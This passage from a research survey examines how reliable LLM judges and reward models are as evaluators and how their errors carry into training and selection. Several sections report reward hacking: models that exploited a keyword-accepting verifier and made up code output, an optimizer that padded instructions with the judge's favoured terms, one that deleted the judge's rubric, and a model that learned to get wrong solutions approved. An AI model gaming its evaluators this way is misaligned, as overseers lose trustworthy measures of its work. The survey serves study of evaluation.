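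They also ran a small experiment on over-optimization, in which training keeps raising a model's reward after its real quality has begun to fall. They trained one reward model on preferences from ordinary judging and another on those from MERG. Quality peaked after 400 training steps with the ordinary reward model, but held up until step 1,200 with the MERG one. They call the result preliminary because it covers one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and only some of the tasks. The experiment also doesn't show whether the recalled knowledge or the more specific rubrics caused the difference.

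### One impression under several headings

A shared rubric doesn't guarantee that a judge assesses each criterion separately. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the scores had rank correlations above 0.93, so most of the criteria were nearly redundant. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without written reasoning, the scores also left about 90% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained, compared with 26% for GPT-4o-mini.

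These correlations could come from a halo effect, or models that write more correct answers could also write more complete ones. The judges were older models, so newer ones may separate the criteria better.

In fiction, judges' scores correlate with at least one surface feature. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a correlation with an absolute value of 0.70 between average sentence length and a panel of judges' scores for how engaging a story was. For people's preferences, the absolute value was 0.59, so judges and people may have been responding to the same thing. Such correlations can't show that a judge relies on a feature, because stories that differ in sentence length also differ in other ways. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead compares answers of about equal length that differ mainly in one feature, such as jargon.

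Judges can also agree with experts on specific, checkable questions. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges and a panel of five experts assessed memorization, validity and structure in AI systems' attempts to discover scientific laws. Agreement between judge and experts, measured by kappa, was 0.77 to 0.84. On all three questions, it was within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

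### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether judges notice real changes by editing texts and comparing the verdicts before and after. They measured two properties:

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(x_{\text{same}})] \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(x_{\text{changed}})]$$

Here $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on a text $x$, $x_{\text{same}}$ is the text after an edit that does not change the construct, and $x_{\text{changed}}$ is the text after an edit that does. $S$ measures invariance and $R$ measures sensitivity, and a perfect judge scores 1 on both.

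A judge that gives every text the same verdict scores $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit scores $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Neither judge measures anything, yet both average 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report $S$ and $R$ separately.

They also prove that every combination of $S$ and $R$ is logically possible. A very consistent judge may therefore miss real changes or detect all of them. The proof uses imaginary judges that react differently to the two kinds of edit, so it doesn't show which combinations training tends to produce.

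Judges must be compared at similar values of $S$, because a judge can raise its $R$ just by changing its verdict more readily. Suppose judge A reacts to 70% of real changes and 40% of harmless edits, while judge B reacts to 50% of real changes and 5% of harmless edits. A has the higher $R$. But if A's threshold were made strict enough to ignore 95% of harmless edits, and A then reacted to only 30% of real changes, B would be the better judge. Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a graded score and set the threshold for a changed verdict themselves, so that every judge had an $S$ of at least 0.90.

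### What the judges missed

The construct in this experiment was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. For example, deleting "older" from "The drug may reduce pain in older patients" makes the claim broader, and replacing "may reduce" with "reduces" makes it stronger. The harmless edits changed only formatting, formality or clause order.

Three people labelled 478 pairs of original and edited sentences without knowing which was which, and any two of them agreed on about 85% of pairs. Chen and colleagues kept 246 edits that a majority said changed the claim as intended and 96 that a majority said didn't change it. They dropped the edits that padded a sentence, because the annotators disagreed about whether the extra words changed its meaning. So $S$ doesn't cover length, one of the surface features that researchers worry about most.

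Across seven judges and four domains, $S$ averaged 0.945 and $R$ averaged 0.319. The last column shows how often a judge gave the same grade when given the same item again.

| Judge | S | R | R for broader claims | R for stronger claims | Repeats its grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 0.83 |
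| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 0.68 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.97 |

The judges missed about two thirds of the real changes, but they reacted to real changes almost six times as often as to harmless edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its grades least often and noticed the most changes, so a developer who chose by repeatability would have rejected the most sensitive judge. Judges that use fewer grades can repeat them more easily, which may partly explain this result. The two judges with the highest $S$ had the lowest $R$, but seven judges are too few to establish a pattern. A stricter threshold also raises $S$ and lowers $R$ in any judge.

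All seven judges noticed broader claims more often than stronger ones, on average 38.3% of the time compared with 26.2%. They caught 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all," but only 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may." Chen and colleagues had predicted this gap because a sentence without its hedge still reads naturally and shows no sign of the deletion. But the judges noticed deleted conditions 37.9% of the time, more often than two of the four kinds of broadening, so the distinction is only a rough guide to what they miss.

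These figures may understate what the best judges can do. Most of the seven were small or inexpensive models, and they graded sentences, while the annotators had the easier task of comparing two versions directly. High invariance is also common outside this experiment. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), adding a single kind of surface noise, such as informal wording, changed only about 2% of a GPT judge's verdicts.

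Chen and colleagues expect majority voting and panels of judges to raise $S$ without affecting $R$, but they have not tested this. They found that steady judges can be insensitive, but they did not show that making a judge steadier reduces its sensitivity.

### Labels that surface features can predict

Developers usually validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with a benchmark's labels. Chen and colleagues argue that this can hide insensitivity, because surface features predict many of the labels. They trained simple models to predict which of two answers each benchmark labels as better from length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters.

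| Benchmark | Labels the surface predictor matched |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

The paper describes this range, 55% to 67%, as covering five public label sets, but it comes from four. The fifth, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time, so it has no comparable figure.

RewardBench's designers kept preferred answers no longer than rejected ones so that judges couldn't succeed by favouring long answers. According to Chen and colleagues, this reversed the problem, so that always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench's labels were the hardest to predict, so ConsistRM's improvement there is better evidence of real judgment than a similar gain on RewardBench would be.

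A judge that matches 67% of the votes in MT-Bench has therefore done no better than a surface predictor. If a judge matches 85 of 100 votes and the predictor matches 67, the judge must match the vote on at least 18 of the 33 pairs that the predictor gets wrong. A developer would learn more from a separate accuracy figure for those 33 pairs than from the overall figure.

"Surface" is a loose description of these predictors, since strings of three to five characters include many whole words. The predictors also learned from each benchmark's own labels, and in the two cases where Chen and colleagues could test them on other benchmarks, they did much worse. A judge that had never seen those labels might be unable to identify which features predict them.

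Human votes were the easiest labels to predict, which may mean people often prefer longer answers regardless of quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found something similar for medical questions, where preferred answers tended to be longer and worse on safety-critical criteria.

For MT-Bench, though, an explanation based on length is hard to reconcile with Norman and colleagues' audit of 21 judges. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's choice was below 0.011. The same judges matched 79% to 85% of the human votes on that benchmark, excluding ties. If the votes mostly followed length, the judges' choices should have too. The votes may follow other surface features, or a simple correlation may miss some of the effect. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one set of instructions and that length bias may reappear with others.

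A judge also may not use the features that predict the labels. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this with judges that had to find the step where an AI agent went wrong. In 310 of 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step, because of how the benchmark's creators had inserted the errors. A judge could therefore find nearly every fault by choosing the last step with reasoning, without understanding the log.

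Judges with no training on the benchmark's labels did not rely on this shortcut. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the faults. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, its accuracy fell by only 4 points, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 9. Two small models that they had fine-tuned on the labels found at least 99.7% of the faults in the original logs, but their accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 points when the reasoning continued past the fault.

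## What happens when a steady but narrow evaluator trains or selects models?

When an evaluator's scores determine which answers a model learns from, repeated errors usually do more harm than random ones. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, but a model can learn to exploit a repeated error. It can do this on new questions only if it can detect where the error applies, and enough random error can also ruin training.

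### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

Suppose a model writes sixteen answers to a question and a judge picks the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection. The answers vary in quality and in polish, which are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. A noisy judge's score is quality plus a random error with the same standard deviation. A biased judge's score is quality plus polish, with no random error. The table shows how far the chosen answer lies above the average answer, in standard deviations. A perfect judge would choose an answer 1.77 standard deviations above average in quality.

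| Judge | Quality of the chosen answer | Polish of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, one reading | 1.25 | 0 |
| Noisy, average of four readings | 1.58 | 0 |
| Biased, one reading | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Biased, average of four readings | 1.25 | 1.25 |

On a single reading, the two judges choose equally good answers. More readings improve the noisy judge's choices but not the biased judge's. Training the model on the biased judge's choices also makes its answers more polished with every round.

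Bias can make the choice worse than random, which pure noise can't do. Suppose the judge counts polish twice as heavily as quality, and polished answers tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.6 between polish and quality. The answer it scores highest of the sixteen would be 0.22 standard deviations lower in quality than an average answer.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a program that marked arithmetic answers right or wrong, then trained small models on its marks. Random errors mostly slowed learning. Results were worse when the program accepted any answer containing a particular word. *Checking the Checkers* gives the final accuracy as 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% when the marks were correct.

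The models did more than insert the word. When the word was "Certainly", they added a polite opening and then reasoned much as before, but they stopped improving once every answer earned full marks. When it was "python", they wrote code and made up its output.

The program's initial error rate did not predict the damage. One version accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one, and accuracy levelled off early. Another accepted wrong answers on only one side, so it made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse. Rejecting correct answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. When the program rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then learned the arithmetic.

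AI judges can have the same problem. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that rewrote another system's instructions to score higher with an AI judge. Adding an opening full of the judge's preferred terms raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, although defect detection became no more accurate. Wahi argues that using a biased evaluator as an objective pushes a system in the wrong direction, rather than just producing one wrong score.

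In another case, the optimizer was supposed to improve the judge itself. It deleted the scoring rubric, the judge stopped giving ratings, and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. These constant ratings were slightly closer to the reference scores than the judge's own ratings, with an average error of 0.92 points instead of 0.96. The optimizer therefore kept the change, even though the ratings, now perfectly consistent, were useless for distinguishing better outputs from worse ones.

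Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what developers observe during this kind of training is generally not enough to tell which wrong answers the checker accepts. Their remedy is to audit some of the answers for correctness.

### What a trained model inherits from its judge

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which of a judge's errors carry over to new questions. In 814 runs, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know." An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Most judges had no access to the correct answers. At the default setting, the main judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to abstain, so they also tested stricter settings.

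At the strictest setting, this judge accepted only answers that it gave at least a 98% chance of being correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance. Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered twelve about capitals of former states, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had named correctly before, but it still named nearly all the present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had declined to name, so it could still produce most of them.

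To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the twelve verdicts. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the new questions about former-state capitals when all twelve verdicts were favourable and 90% when none were.

Training also exaggerated the judges' biases. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The model trained with that judge refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

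By contrast, when a judge mistakenly accepted a single wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Yue and Vance also built a grader that accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary code calculated from the question and answer. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

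This artificial grader always repeats its verdicts, but its errors did not spread, because the model could not tell from a new question which wrong answer would pass. A repeated error spreads only if it follows a recognisable pattern, such as a topic or a style. A grader that favoured long answers made the model's answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. This result most closely matches the concern about surface features.

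Training also passed on little of the graders' knowledge. Training with the answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, corrected only about one extra answer per hundred new questions.

A majority vote of five judges from different developers did not remove the doubt about former states. It still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the two trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they could name before training. The judges mostly rejected the same correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

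The loss was also not visible in the overall figures. For every hundred new questions, models trained by the strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally frequent random rejections. A developer would have to count refusals by kind of question to see the difference.

The same study has a good result for self-consistency. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and used the majority answer as the label if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, this method scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of training on the answer key, and the models refused only 9% and 11% of the former-state capitals they had known. The labels stayed fixed during training, which may have helped avoid the collapses described earlier. But in one of six cases, where the model was overconfident, the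 method scored 3.4 points below training on the answer key. Choosing a suitable cutoff also requires some labelled questions.

These experiments used short factual questions and a penalty that kept the models close to their starting point. In one attempt with a different task, the judges' rejections did not cluster by category, so it is still unclear whether blind spots spread the same way in longer writing.

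### Good correlations and poor choices

A judge can also fail at selection because it can't distinguish between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the answer it scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

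Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. If the judge and the reference both give low scores to every answer to a difficult prompt, the overall correlation rises, but this doesn't help the judge choose among those answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. In the sixteen-answer example, a judge's share of the possible gain equals this correlation, so the expected share here is about 27%, not 47%.

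Ties made the choice harder. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about twenty values, and two-thirds of the pairs it scored were tied. Suppose a judge gives the same score to four answers whose true scores are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The developer then has to pick at random and gets an average true score of 0.74. Two of the four answers in the study came from the same model with the same instructions, which probably made ties more common.

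Direct comparisons recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which answer was better reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised its share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%. This test was easier because it used two answers instead of four and included some deliberately bad ones. The benefit was less dependable with four answers. Still, GPT-5 could evidently tell apart many answers it had scored the same.

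Something similar happens when judges compare whole models. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found that every evaluator tested correlated poorly with human judgments when the models performed similarly. Some of this is expected, because a narrow spread in quality usually lowers correlation. But developers often have to choose between two similar versions of a model, and a high correlation across a mix of strong and weak models is little evidence that an evaluator can make that choice well.

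### Two kinds of low variance

"Low variance" can mean that a judge gives one answer nearly the same score each time, or that it gives different answers nearly the same score. For one prompt, write the score of answer $i$ on reading $j$ as

$$S_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the judge's average score for the prompt, $a_i$ is how far it places this answer above or below that average, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. Developers want the variance of $e$ to be low, but a judge with no variance in $a$ can't tell the answers apart. Giving every answer seven out of ten removes both.

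Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the answers that the model being trained is likely to produce, even if it ranks every pair correctly. The training algorithms they studied use differences in reward to update the model, so small differences produce small updates. If $v$ is the average variance of the rewards across answers at the start of training, the minimum time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$. Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore makes this minimum ten times longer.

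To test this, they moved the scores of a reference reward, which stood in for human preferences, closer together without changing their order. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the compressed reward, the original, and each of five imperfect reward models. The table shows four of these seven rewards.

| Reward used for training | Variance across answers | Pairs of the model's own answers ranked correctly |
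|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Reward model fitted to other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| Reference reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Reference reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward improved the model more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. Across all six rewards (the squeezed reward and five imperfect reward models), the true gain after one pass through the data correlated 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy, including accuracy on other answers, predicted the gain best, at 0.94. The negative correlation is no reason to prefer inaccurate reward models, because there were only six rewards and one was designed to be both accurate and squeezed. In longer training, the imperfect reward models stopped helping sooner and could lower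 the true reward.

The squeezed reward would be perfect for best-of-N selection, where only the order of the scores matters. An evaluator can therefore be ideal for selecting answers but poor for training.

GRPO avoids part of this problem, because dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group magnifies small differences, including any noise. But a group with identical rewards still provides no useful training signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding artificial failures to a group whose answers are all correct. This puts every real answer above average by the same amount, so it still doesn't show which is best.

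Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, proved a related result for a judge whose score is only part of the reward. They trained a model to write reasoning that a second, fixed model used to solve a problem. Half the reward came from whether the solution worked. The other half was the judge's score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning improved the second model's success rate. If the judge gives the same score $c$ to every piece of reasoning in a group, the expected reward is

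$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)\,q - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,q_0$$

where $q$ is the chance of success with the reasoning and $q_0$ the chance without it. Since $c$ and $q_0$ are the same throughout the group, the ranking depends only on $q$ and the judge adds nothing.

A general-purpose AI judge came close to always giving the same score, awarding full marks to 573 of 600 pieces of reasoning, so it would have done well on a test of repeatability. A model trained with this judge solved 51.5% of coding problems, compared with 54.9% for one trained with a reward model that had learned to distinguish good reasoning from flawed versions of it. A model trained without any judge solved 52.3%, close to what the proof predicts for training with a judge that always gives the same score.

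Han and colleagues also found that using five runs of the second model to estimate the improvement worked worse than using three (53.2% against 54.9%). They suggest that the extra averaging hid useful differences. But averaging doesn't shrink real differences, so the gap may just be variation between training runs.

### How much noise can training tolerate?

*Checking the Checkers* covers a simple model that predicts how random errors affect training on right-or-wrong rewards. Let $J$ be 1 minus the share of wrong answers accepted, minus the share of correct answers rejected. The speed of learning is proportional to $J$, so learning stops when $J$ is zero and goes backwards when it is negative. Reversing 40% of all verdicts at random leaves $J$ at 0.2, so the AI being trained should still learn, at a fifth of the speed it would without errors.

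In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the simple model predicts slower learning. Slower learning can itself mean a worse final model, because training budgets are limited. Another study found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Of the 46 training studies that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, 44 used a Qwen model, so the best results may not apply to other models.

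How the errors are distributed also matters. In one study, reversing the rewards for every answer in up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 points of error-free training. Reversing the rewards for only 10% of individual answers lowered the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points, probably because it changed which answers within a group looked best.

Errors spread across every topic can do as much damage as a blind spot. In one of Yue and Vance's datasets, the answer key accepted only certain wordings, so it wrongly rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. After training, Llama abstained on 70% of new questions and scored lower than before. In four of six runs, Qwen answered "I don't know" to every question.

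## How can an evaluator be made steadier without losing validity?

The best way to steady an evaluator depends on why its verdicts vary or go wrong. Averaging verdicts from several judges reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias they share, which can only be corrected with evidence from outside the group. Training can reward accuracy and consistency together. When reasonable people disagree on a question, an evaluator can stay steady by predicting how opinion divides instead of giving a single verdict.

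### How far averaging can go

Suppose $J$ judges score the same answers, each with an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges correlate $\rho$ on average. The variance of the error in their average score is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J}$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. If each judge is typically 10 points off and $\rho$ is 0.4, the average of ten judges is typically 6.8 points off. A hundred judges reduce that to 6.4, and adding more can't bring it below 6.3. If the judges' errors were unrelated, the average of ten would typically be 3.2 points off. Averaging is still safer than steadying a judge by giving more weight to an easy cue such as length, because averaging doesn't change what the judges measure.

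Recent studies have found correlations about this high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but would have been wrong together on fewer than one if their errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, since the test included many items that people disagreed about. But Kohli found a similar figure of 2.0 votes on RewardBench.

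A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. But a developer needs labels to identify the best judge.

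More accurate judges may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench, compared with 0.20 among five small open-weight models. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among three Gemini models, so mixing companies did little to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models had more correlated errors, but it found that sharing a developer increased the correlation.

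Independence among judges helps little if the judges are weak. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs. A mixed panel of six leading and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and was right on 91.5%. On a safety dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel was right more often, 71.3% of the time against 68.0%.

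A developer can't detect the errors that judges share from their scores alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this by substitution in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If every judge overrates long answers by five points, the scores are the same as if long answers really were five points better. The developer therefore needs an outside reference, such as the human marks that Sunkavalli used to calibrate essay graders. But if the reference is one person's erratic marks, all the judges will seem to be wrong together whenever that person is wrong. Afrin and Shihab show that a developer can separate this noise from the judges' real shared error by using two references with unrelated errors.

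### Correcting a bias that judges share

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested several corrections for a strong bias that AI judges shared toward accepting the feedback they evaluated. In the study, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 buggy Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid, and people labelled the feedback written by six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

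The aim was to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The table shows how far the estimates were from the human labels.

| Method | Error in the estimated share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Minority veto, after repairing missing verdicts | 2.8 |
| Regression correction, using five labelled models | 1.2 |

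Much of the majority vote's error came from missing data. About 10% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable, and the rule required eight "valid" verdicts out of 14, so each missing or unreadable verdict counted against the feedback. The minority veto rejects feedback if at least four judges call it invalid, and missing verdicts hardly affected it. The team used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so the veto also depended on them.

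A veto suits this bias because the judges seldom object to valid feedback, so even a few objections are good evidence of a fault. But a veto can't catch faults that every judge misses, and 26% of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges. The veto caught only 30.9% of all the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote.

The veto's estimates were good partly because its mistakes cancelled out. Of 1,000 pieces of feedback, about 925 would be valid and 75 invalid. At the reported rates, the veto would wrongly reject 42 valid pieces and wrongly accept 52 invalid ones, so it would estimate that 93.5% were valid instead of 92.5%. That is accurate enough to compare most models, but nearly two-thirds of the feedback it rejected would be valid.

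If judges are too strict, a veto would reject even more good answers. If each of 14 judges independently rejected 20% of good answers, a majority vote would reject about 1% of them, but letting any four judges veto an answer would reject 30%. The judges in Yue and Vance's study were too strict in this way, rejecting correct answers about former states. A veto also makes little sense when a judge chooses between two answers, because neither choice is the cautious one. Hossain and colleagues found that no single voting rule they tested worked best for every pattern of shared errors, and they recommend using a small labelled set to choose the rule.

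The regression correction estimates the bias and removes it. Suppose a judge accepts a share $p$ of valid feedback and a share $q$ of invalid feedback. If it accepts a share $a$ of a new model's feedback, the share $g$ that is really valid follows from

$$a = gp + (1-g)q \qquad g = \frac{a-q}{p-q}$$

If a judge with $p = 0.97$ and $q = 0.80$ accepts 95% of a model's feedback, the estimated share of the model's feedback that is valid is only 88%. Because $p$ and $q$ are so close, an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate would change this estimate by almost six points. Jain and colleagues therefore fitted all 14 judges and 14 models at once, with a penalty for departing from the human labels.

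The method needed those labels. Without any, its error was 15.8 points, and with one labelled model it matched the best voting rule. The table exaggerates the difference between the 1.2 for five labelled models and the 2.8 for the veto, because the 1.2 is an average over tests on one remaining model at a time, while the 2.8 is the veto's worst result on six models.

The correction assumes that $p$ and $q$ are the same for every model. Training a model against these judges could break that assumption, because the model might learn to write invalid feedback that the judges accept. The correction also doesn't show which pieces of feedback are invalid, so it can help compare models but can't supply a reward for a single answer.

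### Training for accuracy and consistency together

A training objective can reward both accuracy and consistency, and also reward an evaluator for noticing real changes. Let $r(y)$ be the evaluator's score for an answer $y$. One such objective minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \alpha\left[r(y)-r(y_{\text{same}})\right]^2 - \beta\log\sigma\left(r(y)-r(y_{\text{worse}})\right)$$

The first term measures error against trusted labels. The second penalizes different scores for an answer and a harmless rewording of it. The third, in which $\sigma$ is the logistic function, rewards scoring the original above a version with an added fault. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two terms. An evaluator that gave every answer the same score would incur no penalty from the second term but would do badly on the other two.

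In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested the first two terms together. They trained one reward model on human scores and another on the same scores with a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and on versions of its items with changes that should not affect the ranking, such as typos or irrelevant text.

| Category | Original items: standard | Original items: with penalty | Altered items: standard | Altered items: with penalty |
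|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original items in every category but raised it on the altered items in three of the four. Part of the loss may be harmless, because a model can score well on the original items by learning the benchmark's quirks. In the maths problems, for example, the preferred answers all use one format and the rejected answers all use another. On safety, though, the penalty lowered accuracy on both versions. When the researchers used the two reward models to select answers or train on them, an AI judge preferred the results from the model trained with the penalty, by up to 59% of comparisons.

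Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tested all three ingredients with a somewhat different formula. A language model rewrote answers to make one quality, such as factual accuracy, better or worse, and the reward model learned to prefer the better version and to treat some other pairs as ties. The team was wary of using paraphrases as ties, because a paraphrase can accidentally change an answer's quality, so their main method paired two answers with an unrelated question, which made both answers useless.

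This raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2% to 87.8% and improved its performance on altered items. Adding the ties worked better than training on the quality changes alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the edits, and some of the gain may have come from its knowledge. When a weaker model wrote the edits, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 85.2%.

### Stopping before sensitivity falls

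Even a good objective can be pushed too far, so a developer also needs to know when to stop. One proposal is to track Chen and colleagues' measure of sensitivity, $R$, throughout training, using altered answers kept out of the training data and holding the reaction to harmless edits constant. In this invented example, the developer has 400 altered answers:

| Training step | Repeats its verdict | Notices real changes (R) |
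|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 45% |
| 200 | 90% | 52% |
| 400 | 95% | 51% |
| 600 | 98% | 38% |

A developer who looked only at repeatability would keep the last version. With 400 answers, $R$ has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the fall from 52% to 51% is within sampling error, but the fall to 38% is too large to be. The rule would therefore keep the version from step 400. People should check that each edit changes the construct. The edits should also differ from those used in training, or the evaluator may just learn to recognize the editor's style.

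Nobody appears to have tested this rule on a judge. The closest evidence comes from models that write answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to get an evaluator to approve wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Stopping training early can avoid the collapse, as in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, but the evaluator remains just as easy to fool. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the problems kept training stable.

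### Predicting how opinion divides

If 60 out of 100 people prefer one answer and 40 prefer the other, a judge that always picks the first is perfectly consistent but hides the minority's view. A judge that imitates a randomly chosen person each time gives the same answer twice in a row only 52% of the time. A judge that predicts the 60–40 split can give the same prediction every time and still show the disagreement.

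*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to do this by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the real one:

$$D = \sum_k h_k \log\frac{h_k}{m_k}$$

Here $h_k$ is the share of people who chose option $k$ and $m_k$ is the share the judge predicted. In the example, a prediction of 60–40 gives zero and 90–10 gives 0.31. A prediction of 100–0 gives infinity, because it assigns zero share to an option that 40 people chose. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) instead adjusts a judge's internal activity without retraining it. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a research competition, also had entrants predict the labels that particular people gave.

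Without such training, a capable judge may predict human disagreement badly. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6-terra to predict how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs. Its predictions were about three times as far from the real split of labels as the splits from two groups of 50 people were from each other, yet its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100.

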